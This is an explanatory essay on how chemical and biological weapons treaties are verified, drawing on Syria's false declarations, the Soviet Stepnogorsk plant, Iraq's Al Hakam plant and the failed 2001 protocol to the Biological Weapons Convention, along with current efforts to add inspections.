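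A weapons programme can still be detected when its production equipment is flexible. An army needs tonnes of agent, precursors, munitions to put it in, somewhere safe to store it and soldiers trained to handle it. The evidence is likely to lie more in purchases, storage and munitions than in the plant itself. Inspectors see little of this on routine industry visits, so the treaty also allows inspections elsewhere.

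### The inspection nobody has requested

Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country cannot refuse and gets twelve hours' notice, after which inspectors can work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a frivolous request, but only if three quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within twelve hours. The Biological Weapons Convention has neither routine nor challenge inspections.

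No member has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect, although the United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Myanmar of violating it. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples from British territory but did not request an inspection in Russia.

Governments rarely explain why they haven't requested a challenge inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The accuser has to name a site, which may reveal an intelligence source. It may also name the wrong site, or the right one too late. The treaty lets the accused country delay access to the buildings for up to 108 hours after the team lands, although inspectors can watch what leaves the site in the meantime. If they find nothing, the accused can present the result as an acquittal. It can also demand an inspection in return, perhaps of a defence laboratory that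 the accuser would rather keep private. A public accusation, or a request for help with samples, carries much less risk.

Defenders of challenge inspections can argue that they are valuable as a deterrent even if no government ever requests one. That argument was more persuasive in the treaty's first decade. Each year without a request makes the first one a more hostile act, and a government planning to cheat can reasonably expect that nobody will request an inspection.

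The OPCW has no authority to act on its own initiative, as Arias told its council in March 2026. Several governments have exchanged questions about alleged chemical attacks during Sudan's civil war, but he said the organisation had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action. The IAEA, by contrast, can ask for access to an undeclared place without an accusation from a member.

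### Syria

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened airstrikes. It declared 26 sites, which included 27 production plants because one site could hold several. Other countries removed the declared chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 plants.

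The declaration was false. Over the next decade OPCW staff compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and pressed Syria about the gaps. Syria amended it twenty times before the end of 2024, adding a production plant, four research sites, work on six more warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. Syria had resolved seven of the 26 discrepancies that the OPCW raised. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one research centre, and six years later Syria had not explained its presence.

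Meanwhile the attacks continued. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin in 2017 and dropped chlorine cylinders from helicopters on several towns. The chlorine attacks show why the general-purpose criterion matters, because an inspector searching for a stockpile of warfare agent could have overlooked the same chlorine among water-treatment supplies.

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors look again. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 other places may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June Syria declared another production plant, two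 storage sites and a newly found ingredient of nerve agents, according to a UN official's briefing to the Security Council in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

| What went wrong | Stock or capacity | Was the declaration at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs and rockets found in May 2026 | Stock | Yes, the old government omitted them |
| Two production plants, declared late | Capacity | Yes |
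| Four research sites and work on six more agents | Capacity | Yes |
| Chlorine dropped in cylinders | An ordinary industrial chemical put to a banned use | Yes, Syria had to declare chlorine it meant for weapons |
| 75 undeclared cylinders that vanished before a visit in January 2026 | Stock | Partly, but the OPCW knew of them and the new government failed to guard them |

Every row except the last mainly reflects Syria's failure to make honest declarations, and none reflects a failure to deal with what it admitted having. Once Syria had declared a plant, inspectors made sure it was destroyed. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the sarin used in the attacks was left over from old stock or newly produced. In July 2020 the OPCW asked where Syria had developed, produced and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, and it had not received a complete answer by May 2026. Leftover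 agent and new production would have been equally illegal, but new production would mean that a working plant had survived.

An uncooperative government, unsafe roads and not knowing where to look hindered inspectors in Syria more than any lack of legal authority to search. Syria's terms of entry to the Convention in 2013 already let them visit any site that another member identified as part of the Syrian chemical weapons programme, which was close to a standing right of challenge inspection.

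The OPCW detected the deception early and repeatedly. It reported gaps in Syria's declaration from 2014 onward and was never satisfied with any version. Other governments did little that changed Syria's behaviour. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was responsible for the attacks. In 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to make a full disclosure, and in April 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights. In the inequality's terms, detection took months and the response took ten years, and an armed rebellion ended the programme.

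The new government's record is mixed but much better. Its worst lapse involved the 75 cylinders, which the OPCW had asked the authorities to leave at a military base near Aleppo. When inspectors arrived, they learned that someone had taken the cylinders to a scrapyard a month earlier. The authorities opened an investigation. In January 2026, less than two weeks before that visit, the authorities had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents from the old programme, and they handed over about 7,500 more in March. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

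In July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, points out that 19 of the 26 discrepancies were still open, although the 2021 decision had made resolving them a condition. Waiting until they were resolved would have followed that decision exactly, but it would also have punished a government for weapons its predecessor had hidden, and future governments in the same position would have learned that they gain nothing by admitting to such weapons.

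The search is slow. Inspectors visited a little over 20 places between March 2025 and May 2026, pausing in the spring because of fighting in the region. At that pace, the rest would take until about 2031. Syria's representative told the Security Council in September that Israeli attacks had repeatedly interrupted the work. Ibrahim (2026) reports for the Syrian state news agency, in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, that in early November a team found what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria has agreed with the OPCW to speed up the search.

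## Biological plants with a civilian cover: Stepnogorsk and Al Hakam

Inspectors in Syria could look for tonnes of chemical agent and its ingredients. A biological weapons programme may leave much less to find, because bacteria multiply. In theory, forty doublings turn a millionth of a gram into about a tonne. A state with a small seed culture can do without a stored arsenal if it has fermenters, the tanks in which breweries and vaccine makers grow microorganisms. In the breakout formula, its stock can be zero, and the time it needs depends on its production rate.

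For the same reason, there is no biological counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity. In August 1991 Iraq gave the first United Nations (UN) biological inspection team about 70 unopened vials of microbes that it had bought from foreign collections. Iraq said it had already destroyed the working cultures grown from such samples. UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials*, a review by the UN body that inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003, concluded that nobody could verify that claim. Inspectors have to rely mainly on evidence of plants and purchases, which are harder to hide than a vial.

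### Stepnogorsk

The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1975, and then secretly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, did much of the work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government then built a replacement at Stepnogorsk, in a remote part of northern Kazakhstan, next to a civilian plant that gave it cover.

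Stepnogorsk was a mobilisation plant, kept ready to start mass production on a wartime order. Ken Alibek, who directed it in the mid-1980s, later said that it could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of such an order. That is one insider's figure for the plant's design capacity, and the plant never ran at that rate, but Americans who later saw its fermenters, which were several storeys tall, did not doubt its purpose. In peacetime it made only trial batches, so anyone counting stocks there in the 1980s would have found very little. Alibek named several other plants with similar wartime orders, including ones at Berdsk, Omutninsk and Penza.

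Outsiders learned the plant's purpose from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the organisation. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, about ten years after construction began at Stepnogorsk. By then the Soviet Union had broken up and the plant belonged to Kazakhstan, which did not want it. American officials first visited in 1995. The United States then paid to dismantle the plant from the late 1990s into the 2000s, under its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme for former Soviet weapons.

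### The 1992 agreement on mutual visits

Pasechnik's account led Britain and the United States to press Moscow privately. In January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat institutes, where their hosts denied having an offensive programme. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. That September Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement that let each side visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments had agreed on rules for them.

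The visits to civilian sites took place in 1993 and 1994. Western experts who visited Pokrov, a Russian veterinary vaccine plant, believed it had been built to switch to making weapons in wartime. Russian experts visited a disused Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built in the 1940s to fill anthrax bombs, and Russian officials cited its surviving wartime buildings as grounds for their own suspicions.

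The military visits never happened. Russia kept its three main military biological centres closed and demanded equal access in return, and the talks faded out in the mid-1990s. The agreement could raise suspicions on all sides, but it gave no one the authority to decide whether a plant's spare capacity had a peaceful purpose. A government that stopped cooperating lost little.

### Al Hakam

Iraq was not free to refuse. After it lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place until it did. The Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, whose inspectors could go anywhere at any time.

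Al Hakam was Iraq's main biological weapons plant. According to UNSCOM's October 1995 *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation*, which relies on Iraq's later declarations, Iraq chose the site, about 60 km south-west of Baghdad, in March 1988 and was making agent there by April 1989. It saved time by bringing in fermenters from a veterinary laboratory and an old animal-feed plant. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also took over a vaccine plant at Daura, which was making agent by November.

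UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) explains that the American-led coalition did not bomb Al Hakam in the 1991 Gulf War because it had not identified the site beforehand. By its own later account, Iraq destroyed its biological weapons and stored agent that summer and cleaned the sites, but kept the buildings, equipment and materials and hid this production capacity.

UN inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991. Their hosts said the plant made only single-cell protein, microbes grown as animal feed. According to UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*, Iraq's descriptions of the plant kept changing. Iraq had mentioned vaccines as one possible product in May 1991, then mentioned enzymes for animal feed in November, and added fertilisers and a bacterial pesticide in 1992. The first team suspected that the plant was meant to be the next stage of a weapons programme,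 but found no conclusive evidence.

UNSCOM took years to settle whether Al Hakam was a biological weapons plant, and Iraq expanded it in the meantime. The delay was partly because UNSCOM put most of its people on missiles and chemical weapons, where it could destroy what it had already found. Its inspectors also disagreed with one another. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, cites a former official's account of an internal report which concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to make biological weapons. The conclusion infuriated some of the team.

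By early 1995 the inspectors had listed features that did not fit the plant's stated purpose. The table combines evidence from the April 1995 edition of the same UNSCOM report and from the history UNMOVIC later wrote.

| What inspectors found | Why it did not fit |
|---|---|
| Expensive filters on the air entering and leaving the animal house | Animals kept only for feeding trials would not need them. A supplier said Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratories, which Iraq denied |
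| Three separate areas on a site of 3 by 6 km, built in great secrecy | Iraq said the plant would be among the largest of its kind in the world, but could produce no public announcement of it |
| A false end-user certificate for a fermenter (the buyer's statement of where goods will go) | Iraq had named a different site and a different organisation |
| Control by the military industry | The agriculture ministry would normally run an animal-feed project |
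| Planned output of about 500 tonnes a year | Iraq put its national need at 200,000 tonnes or more |
| Pesticide samples taken in 1995 | Nearly all the bacteria lacked the gene that makes the pesticide work |

None of this proved that Al Hakam was a weapons plant. A dictatorship with a large military industry might build an uneconomic feed plant in secret. The pesticide evidence was also weaker than it first looked. UNMOVIC later pointed out that the bacteria might have lost the gene during production. One colony still had it, and nobody had sampled the original stock.

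### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

The strongest evidence came from comparing a country's purchases with what its declared activities could have used. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM tried in the autumn of 1994 to account for all the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired. Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, and hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. A supporting government's information about Iraq's imports was particularly useful because Iraq could not alter records held abroad.

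In 1988, Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium through a purchasing office of its military industry and said it was for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the shipment would have lasted them about 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four or five years, in which time the hospitals could have used at most one tonne.

The packaging was also wrong for hospitals, which normally buy medium in packets of up to a kilogram because it spoils quickly after opening. This shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. Iraq called the order a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept placing its own small orders, including one for two types of medium only months after the purchasing office had imported more than two tonnes of the same types.

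Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the paperwork after the war. None had gone to hospitals in places without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had replaced what the hospitals lost, although Iraq still had plenty. Iraq also produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them. *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, an account by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives somewhat larger totals for all imports before 1991, 42 tonnes bought and 20 missing.

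The team also interviewed more than 50 Iraqi staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials, and used some of them, to make biological weapons. The inspectors reached this conclusion without finding any biological agent.

Accounting for inputs works much better for disproving a cover story than for measuring what a government made. The missing 17 tonnes showed that the hospital story was false, but not how much of the medium Iraq had used, spoiled or thrown away. Publishing the figure also let Iraq know how much medium its next account had to explain. When Iraq submitted a new declaration that summer, UNSCOM suspected that it had adjusted its production figures to account for the missing medium.

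The discrepancy was never resolved. UNSCOM (1999) told the Security Council that it could not establish a material balance for the biological programme. In September 2002 the British government's dossier on Iraq's weapons listed growth medium among the items Iraq had failed to account for, as part of its case that Iraq was still a threat. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no biological weapons stocks.

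### From admission to demolition

In the spring of 1995 Iraq offered to discuss its biological programme if the UN first declared the missile and chemical questions closed. On 1 July, nearly four years after the inspectors' first visit, it admitted for the first time that it had made biological weapons agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons.

The inspectors' work had already exposed the production, but Iraq admitted to the weapons only after General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan on 7 August. Ten days later Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted that month and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

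UNSCOM stopped all work at Al Hakam and sealed its production buildings in December 1995. In May and June 1996 its inspectors supervised the demolition of the whole site, according to FAS's *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*, though one of UNMOVIC's histories dates this to July. The demolition destroyed more than 300 pieces of equipment and some 28 tonnes of growth medium and ingredients. At Iraq's request, UNSCOM spared three industrial chillers for use in hospitals. Iraq then moved one without giving the required 30 days' notice and said it was for a factory, so the inspectors had to put a camera on it.

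UNSCOM left some of the plants that had taken part standing. The vaccine plant at Daura had a legitimate original purpose, so inspectors destroyed the equipment used for weapons, disabled the air system and left the building under monitoring. They did the same at other laboratories and factories that had lent equipment or trained staff.

### Monitoring breweries and universities

By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, though it knew of only five that had played a significant part in the old programme. The rest included 35 research and university sites, 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and eight diagnostic laboratories. Inspectors listed and tagged equipment that could be used for either civilian work or weapons, and Iraq had to report when it moved, altered or acquired any. From 1996 Iraq also had to declare relevant imports. Inspectors compared these declarations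 with reports from the supplying countries, and checked the goods at the border and again once installed.

An inspection team based in Baghdad made most of its visits without notice. In the six months to October 1995 it made more than 150 visits, or almost four per site per year. Most declared chemical plants, by comparison, have roughly a 3% chance of being visited in a given year. The team visited Al Hakam more than 20 times in those six months, about once every nine days. Iraq had needed about three months to get the Daura plant making weapons agent, so inspectors could now detect a conversion at a site they knew about much faster than Iraq could complete one.

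Kraatz-Wadsack concludes that the monitoring deterred Iraq, since nobody has found evidence of banned biological work while it was in place from 1995 to 1998. Iraqi officials, including Hussein Kamel, told UN inspectors that the inspections were a deterrent. Iraq had other reasons for restraint, including the loss of its main plant and its hope of ending the sanctions, so the monitoring may be only part of the explanation. But the monitoring made a secret restart at a known plant very risky.

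UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that cameras were useful at missile sites but less so at biological ones, because Iraq often avoided using the equipment they monitored. Foreign purchases were much harder to hide. More than 200 foreign suppliers and about 80 foreign bank branches had dealt with Iraq's weapons programmes, and their records remained after Iraq destroyed its own.

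Inspectors had sampled too narrowly and too late. Some samples from the early inspections were contaminated with disinfectant and tested positive for Iraq's anthrax strain only years later, when laboratories had better methods. UNMOVIC therefore recommends that inspectors sample widely from the start and keep part of each sample for 15 years. It also warns them not to treat a negative result from a scrubbed plant as evidence that no weapons work took place there.

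Two other lessons concern dual-use equipment. Declaration forms that asked about anything "capable of being modified" confused both the Iraqis and the inspectors, and produced large amounts of data that nobody used. UNMOVIC suggests asking about fewer items, limited to those that are essential to a process and easy for inspectors to recognise. It also recommends deciding early which equipment inspectors will destroy. UNSCOM usually destroyed anything that Iraq had bought or used for weapons, even if identical items were common in civilian industry, which gave Iraq a reason to move equipment and disguise its history.

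### Could an ordinary treaty have found it?

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, after the Gulf War. The Convention has no inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons.

Some of the evidence would still have been available. The import figures came from abroad, and a treaty can require exporters to report their sales. A routine visit would have revealed the site's odd layout, and perhaps the air filters too, unless the managers had covered them to protect trade secrets. But the treaty would have had to list growth medium, and someone would have had to compare the purchases with their stated use. Here, that would have meant questioning a health ministry about supplies that had no connection on paper to an animal-feed plant. A routine inspector in 1991 would probably have left Al Hakam with suspicions but nothing to act on.

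A challenge inspection would have got a team inside Al Hakam, but the team would have found a cleaned plant and a civilian explanation, as UNSCOM did in 1991. UNSCOM succeeded because it could keep coming back, choose its own sites and follow a purchase from one ministry to another. Given good trade data and enough patience, inspectors under an ordinary treaty might therefore have made a well-founded accusation, but they would have been much less likely to get an admission. Iraq's ministers openly linked disclosure to the lifting of sanctions, whereas Russia had no comparable reason to open its military laboratories.

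These powers came from a military defeat and needed a united Security Council behind them, so UNMOVIC doubts that they will serve as a model for other inspections. UNSCOM also depended on governments for most of its staff and much of its intelligence, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. UNMOVIC acknowledges a strong perception that the United States had compromised UNSCOM's independence. Iraq accused UNSCOM of gathering information for an attack. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and inspectors did not return for almost four years.

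South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past weapons programmes and invited inspectors in, had few of these problems. Kazakhstan handled Stepnogorsk similarly. All three governments had already decided to give up the capacity. When a government has not, no treaty gives inspectors even a weaker version of UNSCOM's powers over its biological plants, because negotiations on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001.

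## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention makes each member responsible for its own compliance. Its drafters left out inspections in 1971, and the one serious attempt to add them failed in 2001.

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1969. Yang recounts in *Biological Inspections in Iraq* that drafting sped up once the United States had renounced its programme and the Soviet Union had joined the talks. Few governments then considered germ weapons very useful, since they act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. The United States had given up its weapons unilaterally, and the Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors on principle, so both could accept a ban without inspections.

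### What the treaty bans

Under Article I, members must never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use these agents for hostile purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention later backed a similar test of purpose with lists, quantity limits and inspectors, but the biological treaty has none of these.

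The Biological Weapons Convention bans almost no production capacity. It prohibits equipment "designed to use" microbes for hostile purposes, but a fermenter only grows them, so a country may own as many fermenters as it likes. A country may also keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the treaty sets no figure for how much a vaccine programme needs. Keeping an idle plant like Stepnogorsk breaks the treaty only if its owners intend to make weapons there, and inspectors would have to prove that intent from the plant's design, purchases or staff.

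A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. Yang explained that no member had done so, partly because everyone expected one of the five permanent members to veto an investigation. Russia filed the first complaint in 2022, with allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained.

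### Declarations that nobody checks

Instead of inspections, members exchange annual declarations known as confidence-building measures. They agreed on these at a 1986 conference to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" (quoted in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*). The forms cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws, past weapons work and factories making licensed human vaccines. Declarations are due by 15 April, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* says a late one is much better than none.

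Participation has risen from 106 declarations in 2023 to 113 in 2024 (CBW Events, 2025) and 117 in 2025 by early December (CBW Events, *Slow reading*, 2025). Nobody verifies these declarations, and 72 of the treaty's 189 members had not submitted one for 2025 by then.

Even complete and honest forms would miss most production capacity. If Iraq had filled them in accurately in 1990, it would have had to report its weapons work. But if it had lied only about that, Al Hakam would not have appeared, because the forms do not ask about animal-feed plants. The Daura plant, which made livestock vaccine, would not have appeared either. Members last changed the forms in 2011, making minor revisions and dropping one form.

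### Twenty-one measures, none sufficient

The discoveries in Iraq and Russia persuaded many governments that the treaty needed a way to verify compliance. In 1991 its members asked a group of government experts to study verification from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. Some could work from a distance, such as satellite images, reviews of scientific publications and trade data. Others required access to a site, such as interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and permanent monitoring.

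The experts concluded that no single measure could settle whether a country was complying, but that some would be more useful in combination. For example, inspectors can use a visit to check a country's declaration, which gives them something to compare the site with. They can then look for contradictions, as UNSCOM did when it compared Iraq's import records with the needs of its hospitals.

Combining measures also increases false alarms. Suppose that each of three measures would detect 30% of weapons plants and wrongly raise suspicion about 10% of honest ones, and that their errors are unrelated. If inspectors treated a single warning as grounds for suspicion, they would catch 66% of weapons plants but also suspect 27% of honest ones. If they required two warnings, they would suspect only about 3% of honest plants but catch only 22% of weapons plants. With two weapons plants among a thousand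 sites, the first rule would lead inspectors to suspect about 270 honest plants and catch one or two weapons plants.

In practice the errors are related, because a careful cheat designs one cover story to satisfy every measure. The system therefore needs a way to follow up on suspicions without treating each one as an accusation. The negotiators who tried to turn the experts' work into a treaty spent much of their time on that problem.

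### The draft protocol of 2001

Members set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, in 1994, and talks on a legally binding protocol began the next year. In March 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have created an organisation in The Hague or Geneva with its own inspectors.

Each year, governments would have declared their main biodefence facilities, highest-containment laboratories, some laboratories one containment level below, sites doing certain kinds of work with listed microbes and toxins, vaccine factories and some other large producers. Most breweries, dairies and similar plants would have stayed outside the system, although UNSCOM had monitored such places in Iraq.

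The protocol provided three main ways of getting inspectors to a site:

| Type of visit | Where | What started it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency visit | Declared sites | Random selection | Two weeks' notice, about two days on site, and the host decided what inspectors saw |
| Clarification visit | A site whose declaration was unclear, or that a government seemed to have left out | Another member's question, if talks did not answer it | The host could decline |
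| Facility investigation | Any suspected site, declared or not | Another member's request, approved by a majority vote of the organisation's executive council | The host could protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion |

The organisation could have made at most 120 visits a year, not counting separate investigations of suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks.

Under the protocol, an accuser would have had to win a majority vote to start a facility investigation, and the accused could have lobbied against it before the vote. Chemical challenge inspections are easier to start because they go ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop them. No government has requested one, so facility investigations would probably have gone unused as well.

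### Why the United States rejected it

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that Washington could not accept the draft protocol and that no redrafting would change that. His first objection was that it would not work. Every industrial country has plants that could make biological weapons, and the protocol would have covered only a small share of the many that exist. A cheat could keep its weapons work at an undeclared site, or clean up a declared one during the two weeks' notice before a visit. Other governments might then take a visit that found nothing as evidence of innocence.

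Mahley also argued that the protocol would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". American drug and biotechnology companies had the most to lose from foreign inspectors, since a production strain or a growth recipe can be worth more than the factory, and a small sample might reveal either. The United States had the largest biodefence programme, and declarations and visits might have shown an enemy which diseases American vaccines did not cover. Washington also worried that some members would use the protocol to attack the export controls that limit sales of dual-use equipment.

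Defenders of the protocol, including America's European allies, accepted that visits would seldom catch anyone. They believed visits would make declared sites risky to misuse and so push cheats towards secret plants, which were more expensive and easier to recognise as illegal. They also noted that the host controlled access during visits, that trial inspections had protected trade secrets, and that chemical companies had lived with stricter rules since 1997. Some of the weaknesses the United States complained of were concessions to its own negotiators, who had pressed for fewer declared sites, gentler visits and a harder test for investigations.

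The biodefence objection looked different after the *New York Times* reported in September 2001 that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether anyone would notice. The plant made only harmless microbes. Officials said that both projects were defensive and therefore legal, and they may well have been. Critics replied that the United States would have treated the same work in Iraq as proof of a weapons programme, and that it had left the projects out of its annual declarations.

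The American argument that the protocol would be poor at detecting violations was strong. UNSCOM had far greater powers than the protocol offered, yet its first visit to Al Hakam produced suspicions and no proof. The argument about false assurance is weaker, because it assumes that governments would have trusted the inspectors' reports more than their own intelligence. Britain and the United States kept pressing Moscow after their friendly tour of Biopreparat in 1991. Although the protocol would have been poor at detecting violations, its declarations and its right to investigate would have given suspicious governments something to act on. Rejecting it left them to rely on the Security Council.

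In December 2001, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, the negotiating body. The conference broke up in disorder and resumed a year later with a modest plan for annual discussions of topics such as laboratory security and codes of conduct. Members never formally ended the 1994 mandate, so the group still exists on paper.

### The Working Group

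In December 2022, members set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention. UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* describes this as the first formal discussion of verification in 20 years. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any of the 189 members can block a result.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed no inspections but recommended a second working group on verification, which would consider mandatory declarations, site visits, ways to investigate allegations, and perhaps a permanent agency. That group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference first. The draft also called for a new body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation, and an increase in the convention's permanent staff from four people to seven.

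Members had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force, but the December session closed without a report (CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025)). By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of the text. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) noted that five working days remained for the rest, which contained the issues that delegates had put off arguing about.

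The hardest of these issues was trade in equipment, materials and knowledge. Article X of the treaty promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological technology for peaceful purposes. Iran, Cuba, China and Belarus wanted the report to hold national trade rules to that article in particular, and Iran wanted it to mention export control regimes by name. The United States, France, Germany and Japan preferred a reference to the convention as a whole. The United States also proposed a paragraph describing national export controls as important for preventing proliferation, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 20 August. Without inspections, these controls are one of the few ways to slow or notice the building of a weapons plant, but an importing country that cannot buy a fermenter sees them as breaking the promise in Article X.

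Delegates also disagreed about whether the new bodies should decide everything by consensus, as Russia insisted, and about what powers the annual meeting of members should have. The United States objected to letting non-member donors, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that in recent sessions only Iran and Russia had objected to the general direction, and that the two countries' ministers had agreed a week earlier to cooperate more closely on the convention.

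The disagreement over verification narrowed in August, when a Dutch diplomat won agreement on wording modelled on Article I. The second working group would discuss prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. This wording avoided an argument because it repeated terms everyone had already signed, but it leaves open whether the talks would cover ordinary production plants, which Article I does not mention.

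China and the United States, the two governments with the most influence over the outcome, want different things. In November 2025, China called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. In August 2026, American delegates questioned the phrase "legally binding". President Trump had promised the UN General Assembly in 2025 an "AI verification system that everyone can trust", and the United States and Germany hosted an event on AI tools for the convention during the August session. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) asked how countries could trust a shared system whose reasoning they could not examine, and whether training it on intelligence data might leak secrets. An AI system could help analysts compare trade records, publications and declarations, but it would still need data that governments are not obliged to provide.

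In August Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". The last session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who said that AI could dramatically increase the biological threat (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat*, 2026). The session was due to end on 11 December, and when it opened the group had not yet adopted a report. If the group agreed, its recommendations would go to a review conference in 2027, but binding inspections would still need years of negotiation after that.

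### Scoring treaties by their inspections

Biological weapons are among the most feared weapons, but they have some of the weakest controls. In *Trust but Quantify*, a paper from a two-day research event in April 2026, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested whether more dangerous weapons generally get stronger verification. They scored 31 agreements from an Uppsala University database on a 0 to 100 scale.

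The score combines six features of each agreement. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2. How automatically an inspection starts and how many stages of a weapon's life the rules cover each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and the treaty's provisions on national technical means (a country's own satellites and sensors) have lower weights.

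| Agreement | Score | Access for other parties or inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet long-range weapons) | 58.69 | Missile, bomber and submarine bases, and some factories |
| New START | 56.84 | Missile, bomber and submarine bases |
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | 53.74 | Missile sites, and the gates of one factory on each side |
| 2015 Iran deal | 48.82 | Enrichment plants, centrifuge workshops and uranium supplies |
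| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | Observation flights |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | None |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | All stations, at any time |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Observation of activities on the seabed |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues conclude that the politics of the negotiations explains these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow each had something for the other to inspect and the power to insist on inspections. By contrast, treaties with many members tend to have weaker rules.

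The weights are a matter of judgement, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge by letting users of their online tool change them. A treaty that requires many reports and one that allows a few thorough inspections can swap places in the ranking when the weights change. The Antarctic Treaty's score suggests a deeper problem. The treaty lets its main members inspect any station in Antarctica at any time, yet it scores below a convention with no inspections. The score evidently reflects how much machinery an agreement has, which is not the same as its chance of catching a violation.

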